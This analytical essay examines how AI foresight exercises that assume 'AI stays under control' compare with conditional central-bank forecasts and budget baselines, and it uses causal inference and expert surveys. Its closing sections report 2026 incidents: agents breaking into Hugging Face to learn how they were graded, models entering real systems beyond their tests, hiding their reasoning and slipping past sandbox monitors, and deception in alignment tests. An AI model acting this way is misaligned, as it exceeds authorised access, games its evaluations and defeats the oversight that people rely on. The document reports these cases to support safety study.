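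These tests concern predictions of the interest rate itself. *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2013) also tests forecasts of inflation and economic growth. It uses data from the central banks of the UK and Brazil, which both publish forecasts that assume a constant interest rate and forecasts that assume the path markets expect. For the UK, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld also estimated the interest rates that the Bank of England itself had expected. In theory, forecasts based on the bank's own expectations should be the most accurate and those based on a constant rate the least, but they found hardly any significant differences in accuracy.

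A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose a typical inflation forecast misses by 1.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to interest rates, and a poor rate assumption adds an independent error of 0.3 points. The typical total error is then √(1.5² + 0.3²), or about 1.53 points. The increase from 1.50 to 1.53 is too small to detect reliably in about forty quarterly forecasts.

So an assumption that nobody believes doesn't necessarily spoil a forecast. An author who assumes that AI stays under control because failures of control would be negligible can cite this result, but still has to show that those failures would change the figures as little as fixing the policy variable did.

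### What the Bank of England does now

After inflation rose far above the Bank of England's forecasts in 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) points out that the Bank's central forecast is conditional on assumptions that its Monetary Policy Committee may not share. The forecast takes interest rates, energy prices and exchange rates from the markets, and tax and spending plans from the government. Bernanke advised the committee to put less emphasis on this forecast, publish alternative scenarios beside it, and be "exceptionally clear" in warning readers when it disagrees with the assumptions.

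Bernanke left open whether the committee should publish its own path for interest rates. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised reactions to the review and found that people who follow the Bank had discussed that question extensively. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, proposed a compromise in which the Bank's staff would be responsible for the forecast and use whatever path their models imply, so committee members wouldn't have to reveal their views.

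The Bank's forecasting practice has since changed. In April 2026, when the conflict in the Middle East made energy prices highly uncertain, it published three scenarios and no central forecast. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee, mentions only one other such case in recent memory, at the start of the Covid pandemic. By November the Bank had returned to a central projection, accompanied by two scenarios. The table gives figures from the Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*.

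| | Central projection | Adverse inflation | Weaker demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed interest rate, end of 2027 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Inflation, end of 2027 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Inflation, end of 2028 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Inflation, end of 2029 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Average rate from the Bank's policy model, compared with the central projection | – | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points lower |

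The Bank assumed the same interest rates in all three columns. It varied energy prices, how much wages and other prices respond to them, and the strength of demand. The last row comes from a separate step, in which the staff used a model to choose the rates. The committee can see from the table that unchanged plans would leave inflation at 3 percent in the adverse case, and roughly how much tighter policy would need to be.

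### A baseline of unchanged laws

Budget offices fix a policy variable too. The US Congressional Budget Office publishes ten-year baseline projections that assume tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. In its February 2026 baseline, the office projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion for 2026 and federal debt of 120 percent of GDP in 2036.

Hardly anyone expects Congress to leave tax law alone for ten years, but the baseline is useful because members can compare a bill with it. Suppose a new tax raised 1 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If interest on the debt and economic growth roughly cancel out, debt in 2036 would be about 110 percent of GDP instead of 120. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely Congress is to pass the tax.

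A false or doubtful assumption is acceptable in both the Bank's forecast and the current-law baseline because the intended reader sets the variable and could actually choose the assumed value, and because readers know what the forecasters assumed. Controllability only partly meets these three conditions.

### Who sets controllability

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book on long-term policy analysis by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND, sorts the elements of such an analysis into four groups. Policy levers are the actions that decision-makers can choose. Uncertainties are factors outside their control that affect how well those actions work. Relationships are the ways actions and uncertainties lead to outcomes, such as the equations of a model. Measures are the standards people use to judge the outcomes.

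In the Bank's November projections, the interest rate is a lever, the price of gas is an uncertainty, the effect of gas prices on wages is a relationship (also uncertain), and the gap between inflation and 2 percent is a measure. The Bank kept the interest rate the same across its three projections and varied the price of gas and its effect on wages. Similarly, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* assumes no UK policy intervention and lets controllability differ between scenarios.

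Controllability doesn't fit into one group. It depends partly on how much safety work developers do and which systems they release, and these are levers for the developers. It also depends on alignment difficulty, which is a fact about the technology that nobody can choose. And it depends on what other developers and governments do. The same item can be a lever for one reader and an uncertainty for another:

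| What controllability depends on | An AI developer | The government of the country where the developer is based | A labour ministry in another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety work | Lever | Partly a lever, through funding and rules | Uncertainty |
| The developer's decisions to release systems | Lever | Partly a lever, through rules | Uncertainty |
| Alignment difficulty | Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Uncertainty |
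| Decisions of developers abroad | Uncertainty | Mostly uncertainty, with some influence through diplomacy | Uncertainty |

Whether people can direct and stop an AI system in 2035 is an outcome of all four rows. Controllability is therefore more like inflation than like the interest rate in an inflation forecast. A committee can decide to keep the rate at 4 percent, just as developers can decide to double their safety budgets. But the committee can only aim for 2 percent inflation, and people can likewise aim to keep AI under control but can't simply decide that it will stay so.

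Central banks also assume values for things they don't set, such as the price of gas, and those assumptions have led to forecast errors. According to Taylor, the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that changes in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, along with other global factors, explained much of the peak error of 2022. Even if the Bank could not have foreseen the invasion, a single assumed path for energy prices gave the committee little warning of what could happen. In November 2026 the Bank showed a second path, with oil about 30 percent and gas a little over 50 percent more expensive. Forecasters can at least take their central figure for energy prices from futures markets, but no comparable market exists for the controllability of AI systems in 2035.

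### Whether the assumed value is attainable

The committee can keep its interest rate at 4 percent for as long as it likes, but the assumption of a constant rate works only over a limited period. Goodhart reports that when the Bank's staff ran simulations much beyond two years, the constant rate produced nonsensical trends, and they had to replace it with a rule that raised or lowered the rate in response to the economy. Likewise, the assumption that AI stays under human control is much stronger if it extends to 2045 than if it stops at 2028.

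The larger doubt is whether anyone can keep control of the systems of the 2040s at all. To separate the parts of this problem, suppose that three developers build the most capable AI systems. There is a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy and ordinary safety work is enough to keep control, a 30 percent chance that it is hard and people keep control only if all three developers double their safety work, and a 20 percent chance that nothing the developers can do in time will be enough. One of the three commissions a foresight exercise. Its managers can double their own safety work, and they think that each of the other two developers has an independent 60 percent chance of doing the same.

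| What the exercise fixes | Calculation | Chance that people keep control |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers do ordinary safety work | 50% | 50% |
| The commissioning developer doubles its safety work | 50% + 30% × 0.6 × 0.6 | 60.8% |
| All three developers double their safety work | 50% + 30% | 80% |
| "AI stays under control" | by assumption | 100% |

The managers' own choices account for about 11 of the 50 percentage points between ordinary safety work and certain control, the other developers' choices for about 19, and the technology for 20. An exercise that fixes control at 100 percent attributes all 50 to the managers. If they read it as a plan, they may believe they have chosen an outcome that they had no power to choose.

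These probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks alignment is almost certainly easy would get a much smaller gap. With probabilities of 95, 4 and 1 percent, ordinary safety work alone would keep AI under control in 95 percent of cases, and treating control as fixed would do little harm for many purposes. How well the comparison with interest rates holds therefore depends on how difficult alignment is.

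Woodford makes a related distinction within monetary policy. A central bank can achieve almost any average inflation rate in the long run, so a numerical inflation target makes sense. It has little effect on average employment over long periods, so a fixed long-run employment target could be futile. People who assume that humans will keep control of AI treat control like inflation, as something that enough effort will achieve. Control might turn out to be more like employment, which monetary policy can influence only for a while.

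### Whether readers know the condition

An interest rate assumption is easy to state, but readers can still misunderstand it. Goodhart complained that few commentators knew exactly how the Bank constructed its market path. Taylor describes a more serious confusion, which is that commentators have often mistaken the market curve for the path of rates that people expect. The curve has recently been higher than that path because investors often want extra compensation for tying up their money when future rates are uncertain.

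At the rates on the market curve, inflation should have fallen below 2 percent in the second and third years. The published forecasts ended near the target instead, which made sense in the Bank's main model only if households and firms were about to spend more than usual. That extra spending didn't happen, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the forecasts repeatedly overestimated inflation and underestimated unemployment. Taylor thinks the assumptions were partly to blame, because they forced the model to produce shocks that never came. If the forecasters had disclosed only that they used the market curve, most readers couldn't have noticed that the inflation forecast depended on a spending boom.

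Still, the Bank's conditions are numbers, so it can learn from its mistakes. Its staff took the August 2021 forecast, replaced the assumed energy prices, exchange rates, interest rates and government budgets with the actual ones, and reran the models. This let them separate the error caused by wrong assumptions from the error that had other causes.

Nobody could do the same with an exercise that assumes only that AI "stays under control". Suppose a 2026 projection has GDP growing by 5.4 percent in 2029, but it grows by 3 percent. Meanwhile, several banks have withdrawn AI agents that kept approving loans against instructions, though every agent stopped when someone switched it off. The author can say that control failed and the projection was never tested, while a critic can say that control held and the projection was wrong. They would have less to argue about if the author had assumed,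 for example, that firms leave at least 95 percent of their agents running and that no agent operates for more than a day after its owner tries to stop it.

### Assuming no action and assuming success

The constant-rate forecast and the current-law baseline are also safer than they look, because both usually assume that policymakers do nothing new. If a problem is coming, it appears in the figures. The baseline with debt at 120 percent of GDP gives Congress a reason to act, and the constant-rate forecasts that Goodhart admired gave the committee a reason to raise rates promptly. Such a forecast may turn out wrong because the committee acted on it and kept inflation from reaching the forecast level.

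Assuming that AI stays under control means assuming that somebody solves a problem that is still open. The equivalent in budget forecasting would be a baseline in which Congress always finds a way to hold debt at today's share of GDP. Projected debt for 2036 would then be the same share of GDP however much Congress cut taxes, so members could not learn from the projection that a tax cut was unaffordable. Monetary economists know this difficulty well. Goodhart cites work by Bernanke and Woodford on the case where markets expect the central bank to offset every shock perfectly. The markets' inflation forecasts then always equal the target, so they contain no information about whether the bank needs to act.

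In the three-developer model, ordinary safety work by everyone corresponds to a constant rate. With that baseline, the managers would see a 50 percent chance of losing control and could ask what reducing it would require. If the exercise assumed control instead, they would see no chance of losing it, whether they doubled their safety work or halved it.

There are exceptions on the budget side. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the federal trust fund for highways will run out of money in 2028 and the one for old-age pensions in 2032. The law then requires cuts in spending and benefits, but the Congressional Budget Office's baseline assumes that the spending continues. This assumption makes the problem more visible to someone worried about federal debt, but it hides a legally required pension cut from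 a worker who plans to retire in 2033.

So a baseline that assumes control can still expose the problem a reader needs to see. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues assumes control, but a labour ministry can still learn from it that unemployment could rise sharply. The asymmetry counts against the assumption when the reader could influence control, or when the exercise compares policies that affect it. It matters much less otherwise, as when a ministry is planning a retraining budget.

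### The defender's best reply

Defenders can turn to the option that Woodford favours. In forecasts by Norway's central bank, inflation returns to its target because the bank assumes that it will do whatever is appropriate to bring it back. Many academic economists prefer this baseline, which presumes success, to one with a constant interest rate. Assuming no new action can also be absurd. Developers already do safety work and will presumably do more as their systems become more capable, so nobody expects them to apply the methods of 2026 to the systems of 2035. Defenders can therefore argue that AI foresight may assume that developers and governments will do their jobs, just as central banks assume that they will do theirs.

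This reply refutes the claim that a baseline must never presume that people solve a problem. But Norway's central bank forecasts more than inflation's return to the target. It also publishes the path of interest rates it expects to need and the effects on the economy along the way, so readers can judge whether the bank will accept those effects. The bank also sets the interest rate itself.

Woodford adds a test of whether such a promise is believable. If a central bank keeps policy loose today and forecasts every year that it will bring inflation down in two years' time, people have no reason ever to expect the reduction. The policy that a forecast assumes for next year should be the one the bank will want to choose then, unless something unexpected happens.

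An AI foresight exercise can meet a similar standard if it describes how people keep control. It might assume that the leading developers double their safety staff by 2028 and delay each new system by six months for testing. It would then lower its growth figures to account for the delays. Readers in 2028 could check both assumptions. If the developers had hired half as many people as assumed and were releasing systems without delay, the next edition would need a different baseline, or at least an explanation of why the author still expected people to keep control.

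## Working out what "if control holds" implies

Suppose a finance ministry asks two analysts how fast the economy will grow if AI stays under human control. One analyst lists the possible futures, discards those in which people lose control, and averages growth over the rest. The other keeps every future, changes those in which people lose control so that people keep it, and averages growth over them all. Both label their figure "assuming control holds", but the figures will usually differ.

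Conditioning on control means discarding the futures in which control fails. The remaining futures also contain whatever made control hold in them, such as slow progress or a large safety budget. Setting control means rewriting the futures so that control holds in all of them, without changing the probabilities of its causes.

### Seeing a sprinkler on and turning it on

*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on themselves can infer neither.

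Suppose half the days in a year fall in the dry season, when it rains on 10 percent of days, and half in the wet season, when it rains on 50 percent. The sprinkler runs on 80 percent of dry-season days and 20 percent of wet-season days. On a day when the sprinkler happens to be running, the chance of rain is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18 percent. If the gardener switches it on every day, the chance of rain is the yearly average, 30 percent.

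In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(Y|C) is the probability of Y in cases where C turns out to be true, and P(Y|do(C)) is the probability of Y when someone makes C true. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* defines do(C) using a causal model, which has one equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes and some random factors. To calculate the effect of do(C), the analyst replaces the equation for C with a constant and keeps every other equation.

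In an AI exercise, C could be "people keep control of AI until 2035" and Y could be "the economy grows by more than 10 percent a year". The speed of AI progress may affect both, as the season affects the rain and the sprinkler. Conditioning on control, unlike setting it, then changes how likely fast progress is.

### AGI dates with and without nuclear war

Forecasters often ask when AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, given that no other catastrophe happens first. Scott Garrabrant's post *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* argues that this is usually the wrong question, using the example of a forecaster called Alice. Alice thinks that if nuclear war were impossible, AGI would arrive within the next 100 years, with every date equally likely. She thinks the same about an extinction-level nuclear war if AGI were impossible. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first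 prevents the other.

If Alice ignores war, her median date for AGI is year 50. Conditioning on AGI coming before any war makes the median much earlier, because a later AGI date leaves more time for a war to happen first.

| When AGI would arrive | Chance, ignoring war | Chance that war has not come first | Chance of both | Share of the futures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–25 | 25% | 87.5% | 22% | 44% |
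| Years 25–50 | 25% | 62.5% | 16% | 31% |
| Years 50–75 | 25% | 37.5% | 9% | 19% |
| Years 75–100 | 25% | 12.5% | 3% | 6% |

In the futures that remain, the AGI date is the earlier of the two dates. It falls after year *t* only if both dates do, which has a probability of (1 − *t*/100)². This equals one half at the exact median, *t* = 100 × (1 − 1/√2), or about year 29. Garrabrant's post gives 33 years, which is the mean, but this slip doesn't affect the argument. The mean is the probability that AGI is still to come, added up over all years, which is the integral of (1 − *t*/100)² from 0 to 100, or 100/3.

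Alice's view of AI research is the same in both calculations. The 21-year gap between the medians comes entirely from discarding some futures, so a reader who took "year 29" to measure how fast the technology is moving would be badly misled.

Garrabrant suspects that most people answer as if other catastrophes were "magically not a thing", and thinks that this is the more useful question anyway. The post defines it with a procedure that starts by drawing a future at random. If that future ends in nuclear war in year 40, the procedure replaces it with one in which neither war nor AGI has happened by year 40, and repeats this until a future ends in AGI. Conditioning in effect also redraws the futures that end in war, but the replacement could have AGI in year 5, so it overrepresents early dates. A commenter pointed out that Garrabrant's procedure gives Alice a median of 50 years, as it should.

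Another commenter described a stranger effect of excluding catastrophes from a forecast. Suppose people will probably land on another planet in 50 years, but some disaster might delay them. The worse the disaster, the later the expected date. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the forecaster excludes it, and the expected date suddenly moves earlier.

The same could happen to a growth forecast. Suppose growth will be 10 percent unless there is a serious AI incident, which has a 30 percent chance. If the incident would reduce growth by 2 points, expected growth is 9.4 percent, and if it would reduce growth by 6 points, 8.2 percent. But if the incident is so severe that the author classes it as loss of control, the forecast excludes it and returns to 10 percent. Setting control to hold doesn't fix this, because stipulating that the incident never happens also gives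 10 percent. The author has to say which incidents count as loss of control.

### When the catastrophe has shared causes

Alice's two dates are independent, but several commenters doubted that real ones are. One noted that the pace of technology and political developments could affect both AGI and nuclear war, which would make it unclear what Garrabrant's procedure measures. Another argued that climate change leads to military conflict, which raises the risk of nuclear war and also speeds up computing. The early computer ENIAC, for example, calculated artillery tables and simulated nuclear weapons.

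For example, suppose half of all futures are tense and half are calm. In a tense future, an arms race speeds up AI research, so AGI arrives at a random date in the next 60 years. Nuclear war also comes at a random date in that period, independently of AGI. In a calm future there is no war, and AGI arrives at a random date in the next 100 years. If we remove war but the arms race continues, the median AGI date is year 37.5. If we remove the arms race too, it is year 50. Garrabrant's procedure sometimes replaces a tense future with a calm one, so it gives about year 40, which matches neither case.

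Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem. They call an event that makes another one impossible a competing event. Someone who has died of heart disease, for example, can't die of prostate cancer. Garrabrant's procedure uses only the rate at which AGI arrives in futures where neither event has happened yet, which corresponds to what statisticians call a cause-specific hazard. Researchers often use such rates to calculate the chance of dying of one disease in a world where nobody can die of anything else. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* warns that this works only if the causes of death are independent after adjusting for the patient characteristics in the analysis. Otherwise the results can't be interpreted as probabilities.

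*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) describes the risk of prostate cancer death if doctors had "somehow eliminated" other deaths. It argues that this quantity has a clear meaning only if there is a sufficiently well-defined way to eliminate them. Such a method is hard to imagine. Even when a competing event is easier to prevent, preventing it can be unrealistic. For example, going home is a competing event in a study of infections that patients catch in hospital, but no hospital would keep every patient who had recovered. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) concludes that researchers must decide how to handle competing events when they define their question, rather than simply adjust for them afterwards.

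Loss of control is a competing event for most of what AI foresight studies, and no simple intervention is known to prevent it. Assuming that control is certain to hold is therefore incomplete until the author says how it holds. AI stays under control both in a world where alignment turned out to be easy and in one where developers waited five years before each release, but the economies of these two worlds grow at different speeds.

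### An invented growth example

The following example uses invented numbers. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 500 have fast AI progress and 500 have slow progress. People keep control in 300 of the fast futures (60 percent) and 475 of the slow ones (95 percent). Where they keep control, the economy grows by 15 percent a year with fast progress and 3 percent with slow progress.

| Method | Fast futures in the average | Slow futures in the average | Average growth |
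|---|---|---|---|
| Setting control | 500 | 500 | (500 × 15% + 500 × 3%) / 1,000 = 9% |
| Conditioning on control | 300 | 475 | (300 × 15% + 475 × 3%) / 775 = 7.6% |

Conditioning on people keeping control lowers the chance of fast progress from 50 percent to about 39 percent, because people lose control more often when progress is fast. Neither average is an overall growth forecast, because the example doesn't specify growth in the other 225 futures, where people lose control.

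For two equally likely cases, the gap between the averages is one quarter of the difference in the chance of control, times the difference in growth, divided by the overall chance of control. Here that is 0.25 × 0.35 × 12 / 0.775, or about 1.4 points. The gap is zero if the speed of progress has no effect on control. Someone who expects advanced AI to do most of the safety research might think control is likelier in fast futures. If we swap the 60 and 95 percent, conditioning gives 10.4 percent, which is higher than the figure from setting. An author therefore needs a view on how speed affects control to know which way the assumption biases a growth figure.

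### The coherence check

The distinction matters even if a set of scenarios has no probabilities, and therefore no average that could be wrong, because anyone who assumes control still has to decide what else is true in the scenario.

Economists face this problem when they forecast with an assumed oil price. In *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026) fed a path for the oil price after the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz into a 37-variable model of the US economy. In the model, the most likely causes of that path were an oil price shock combined with a boom in demand. When they attributed the same path to an oil supply disruption alone, the model forecast higher inflation and slower growth. The forecast therefore depended on why oil was expensive as well as on its price.

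The version with only a supply disruption is what *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) calls a structural scenario. The forecaster chooses which causes may depart from their normal behaviour, and all the others keep their usual probabilities. This usefully shows how large a departure the scenario requires. In Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer's model, the supply disruption had to start with a shock of about six standard deviations. Under the normal distribution that the model assumes, an upward shock at least that large has roughly one chance in a billion.

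An author who assumes that AI stays under control can run a similar check without a model, by asking what must have happened for control to hold and whether the scenario includes it.

| Why people keep control | What the scenario should then contain |
|---|---|
| Developers release new systems more slowly | Later dates for each capability, and lower growth until then |
| Developers and governments spend much more on safety | Researchers and computing power that are unavailable for other work |
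| Countries agree to limit the most capable systems | Inspections, a reason for rivals to comply, and less investment in chips |
| Alignment turns out to be easy | No visible cost, but a statement that the results depend on it |

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI mostly works without a person beside it by 2030. Slower releases would be hard to reconcile with that date. Having people check everything the systems produce would also be hard to fit in, since those people would count as workers. The scenario makes most sense if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, or if AI systems can reliably supervise one another. Stating these conditions would let readers judge whether they are plausible.

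The check can also change the growth estimates. Suppose that in 100 of the invented example's 300 fast futures with control, people keep control only because developers delay their systems, and growth in those futures is 9 percent instead of 15. Average growth over all 775 futures with control then falls from 7.6 to 6.9 percent. The estimate from setting control falls less, from 9 to 8.4 percent, because it still includes 200 fast futures in which nobody delayed anything and people would have lost control.

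A scenario that fails the check may still be possible, but it describes an unusual future. A reader who takes it as typical of the futures in which things go well will expect too much growth and too little spending on safety.

### When to set and when to condition

Setting is the better choice for isolating one mechanism, such as the effect of automation on growth. Cancer researchers often want something similar when they use net survival, the chance of surviving for a given time after diagnosis in a hypothetical world where patients can die only of their cancer. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* reports that net survival is the most common measure for following trends, although some statisticians would rather "stick to this world".

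For example, suppose half of all patients with a cancer die of something else, and the cancer kills 40 percent of the rest. Then 20 percent of patients die of the cancer. If better heart treatment cuts the share who die of something else to a quarter, 30 percent die of the cancer, even though cancer care is as good as before. The hypothetical figure stays at 40 percent. According to *Marginal measures and causal effects using the relative survival framework*, both kinds of figure are legitimate, and the choice between them depends on the research question.

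Growth projections have the same problem when an author revises them. Suppose the author in the invented example becomes more pessimistic about safety and lowers the chance of control in fast futures from 60 to 40 percent. The conditional growth figure drops from 7.6 to 6.6 percent, though the author has not changed their view of how AI affects the economy. With control set, the figure stays at 9 percent. Setting control also helps two economists compare their growth models when one is far more worried about loss of control than the other.

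Conditioning suits a reader who can't influence whether control holds and has to plan for the futures in which it does, such as a labour ministry with a retraining budget. Suppose a million clerks need retraining after fast progress and 200,000 after slow progress. Setting control gives an average of 600,000, and conditioning on it gives about 510,000. The lower figure is the better guide because fast progress is less common in the futures where the ministry's budget will matter.

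Someone who can influence whether AI stays under control needs to know what their own action would do, and they can't learn that by conditioning on control holding. The blogger Dynomight makes the general point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which criticises the proposal to make decisions with prediction markets that cancel all bets unless a certain event happens. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces deaths only slightly, if at all. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the US is one in three if Hillary Clinton wins the presidency. Voters can't use that figure to decide, because whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both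 the election and the chance of an attack. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets, disagrees with Dynomight and argues that people should base decisions on the same estimate that wins bets.

An exercise that compares policies should instead set the policy, let control vary, and report the effects on both control and growth. Young and colleagues give an extreme example of what goes wrong otherwise. If a hormone treatment instantly killed every prostate cancer patient through heart disease, none would die of prostate cancer, and the treatment would seem to protect against it. Reporting its effect on both kinds of death reveals the problem. Similarly, a reckless release policy can look good if the exercise averages growth only over the futures in which people keep control, because that average leaves out the futures in which the policy led them to lose it.

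## What disagreement about alignment difficulty permits

If people are almost certain to keep control of AI, setting control and conditioning on it give nearly the same growth figure, because there are almost no futures without control to rewrite or discard. Experts disagree about whether people are that likely to keep control. Some foresight writers conclude that they should leave the question out, and others that they must vary the answer between scenarios. Which group is right depends partly on what the experts disagree about, and much of their dispute concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

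### What the surveys measure

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. In the ninth survey, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, both from any source and directly caused by AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

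That article contrasts the panel's figures with a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades, an estimate it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Anyone who gives extinction a 25 percent chance must give the death of a tenth of humanity at least the same chance, so the gap is no smaller than it looks, although "the next few decades" may extend past 2050. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years, which is also high. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, and adds that Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

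None of these figures is the chance of losing control. AI systems could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, and an obedient system could help someone kill that many. Suppose half of the panel's 2 percent involves loss of control, and one in five losses of control kills that many people. The chance of losing control by 2050 is then 1 percent divided by 0.2, or 5 percent. If four in five do, it is 1.25 percent. An author who uses 2 percent in an exercise as the risk of losing control is assuming something about these proportions, probably without noticing.

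The wording of questions has long been a problem in surveys about AI risk. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which is now mainly of historical interest. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely.

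A median also doesn't reflect how high a minority's estimates are. If 90 of 100 experts say 0.5 percent and the other 10 say 30 percent, the median is 0.5 percent but the average is about 3.5 percent. A ministry that trusts all 100 equally should plan with the average.

Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. In one described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. One researcher might want this even if the risk were 1 percent, and another only if it were 50 percent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts which AI risks matter most and how severe they could become, and found that many could be catastrophic. These results show that concern about AI is widespread, but an author can't use them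 to determine whether loss of control is too unlikely to affect a growth projection.

### Manageable with effort, or lost by default

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the disagreement to differing views on its three conditions for loss of control: capabilities, propensities and deployment. Some experts find loss of control implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

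The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are among the best-known optimists. Narayanan also co-authored the LEAP paper. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that people could stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they are still "cautiously optimistic", but with more conditions. They think people can control increasingly capable agents only if they invest enough in control, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to what can go wrong before a model's release, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

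People at the other end expect control to fail unless something prevents it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in "Control Inversion", a paper described in Import AI (2025), that a tool gives its user power, but that AI will increasingly absorb power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He says people who built a superintelligence would be in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes restricting AI that can outthink people until alignment catches up. According to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very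 near term.

One disagreement is over whether control requires alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan would put extra money into control methods, which limit what an agent can access and monitor what it does, because they expect this to achieve more than further alignment work. If they are right, people could keep control even if alignment proves very hard. Aguirre's argument implies that such methods stop working once an AI is much smarter than the people overseeing it.

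They also differ on how much warning people will get. Kapoor and Narayanan think dangerous behaviour will become visible while agents are still too weak to do serious harm, so companies and governments will have time to respond. Someone who expects AI to learn to hide its behaviour, or to improve very suddenly, has less reason to count on that.

Even the optimists expect AI to stay under control only if companies spend money on control methods and adopt them. An author who cites Kapoor and Narayanan to justify a growth projection should include that spending in the projection and explain why companies that neglected basic precautions in 2026 would behave differently by 2030.

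### The evidence from 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the worrying behaviours as rudimentary and found that models showing them in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That summer, agents caused damage outside the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

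Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four similar cases, in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

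Many security practitioners blame the companies for failing to take basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly blame misalignment. These explanations are compatible, since a configuration error explains how an agent could reach a stranger's server and misalignment explains why it broke in. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they don't think the problem of controlling more capable agents is solved. They call these events loss-of-control incidents. Under the stricter definition, in which people have no clear way to regain control, the events were closer to near misses.

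Monitoring has become harder too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments), recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. This weakens the case for expecting plenty of warning, since overseers can respond only to behaviour they notice.

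OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for both sides. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned release because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, so a newer model isn't necessarily better aligned. But the company found the problem in its own tests, and its managers gave up a planned release because of it.

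The most encouraging figures concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to Help Net Security, when Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The twelvefold fall between two related models shows that developers can correct at least some bad behaviour quickly.

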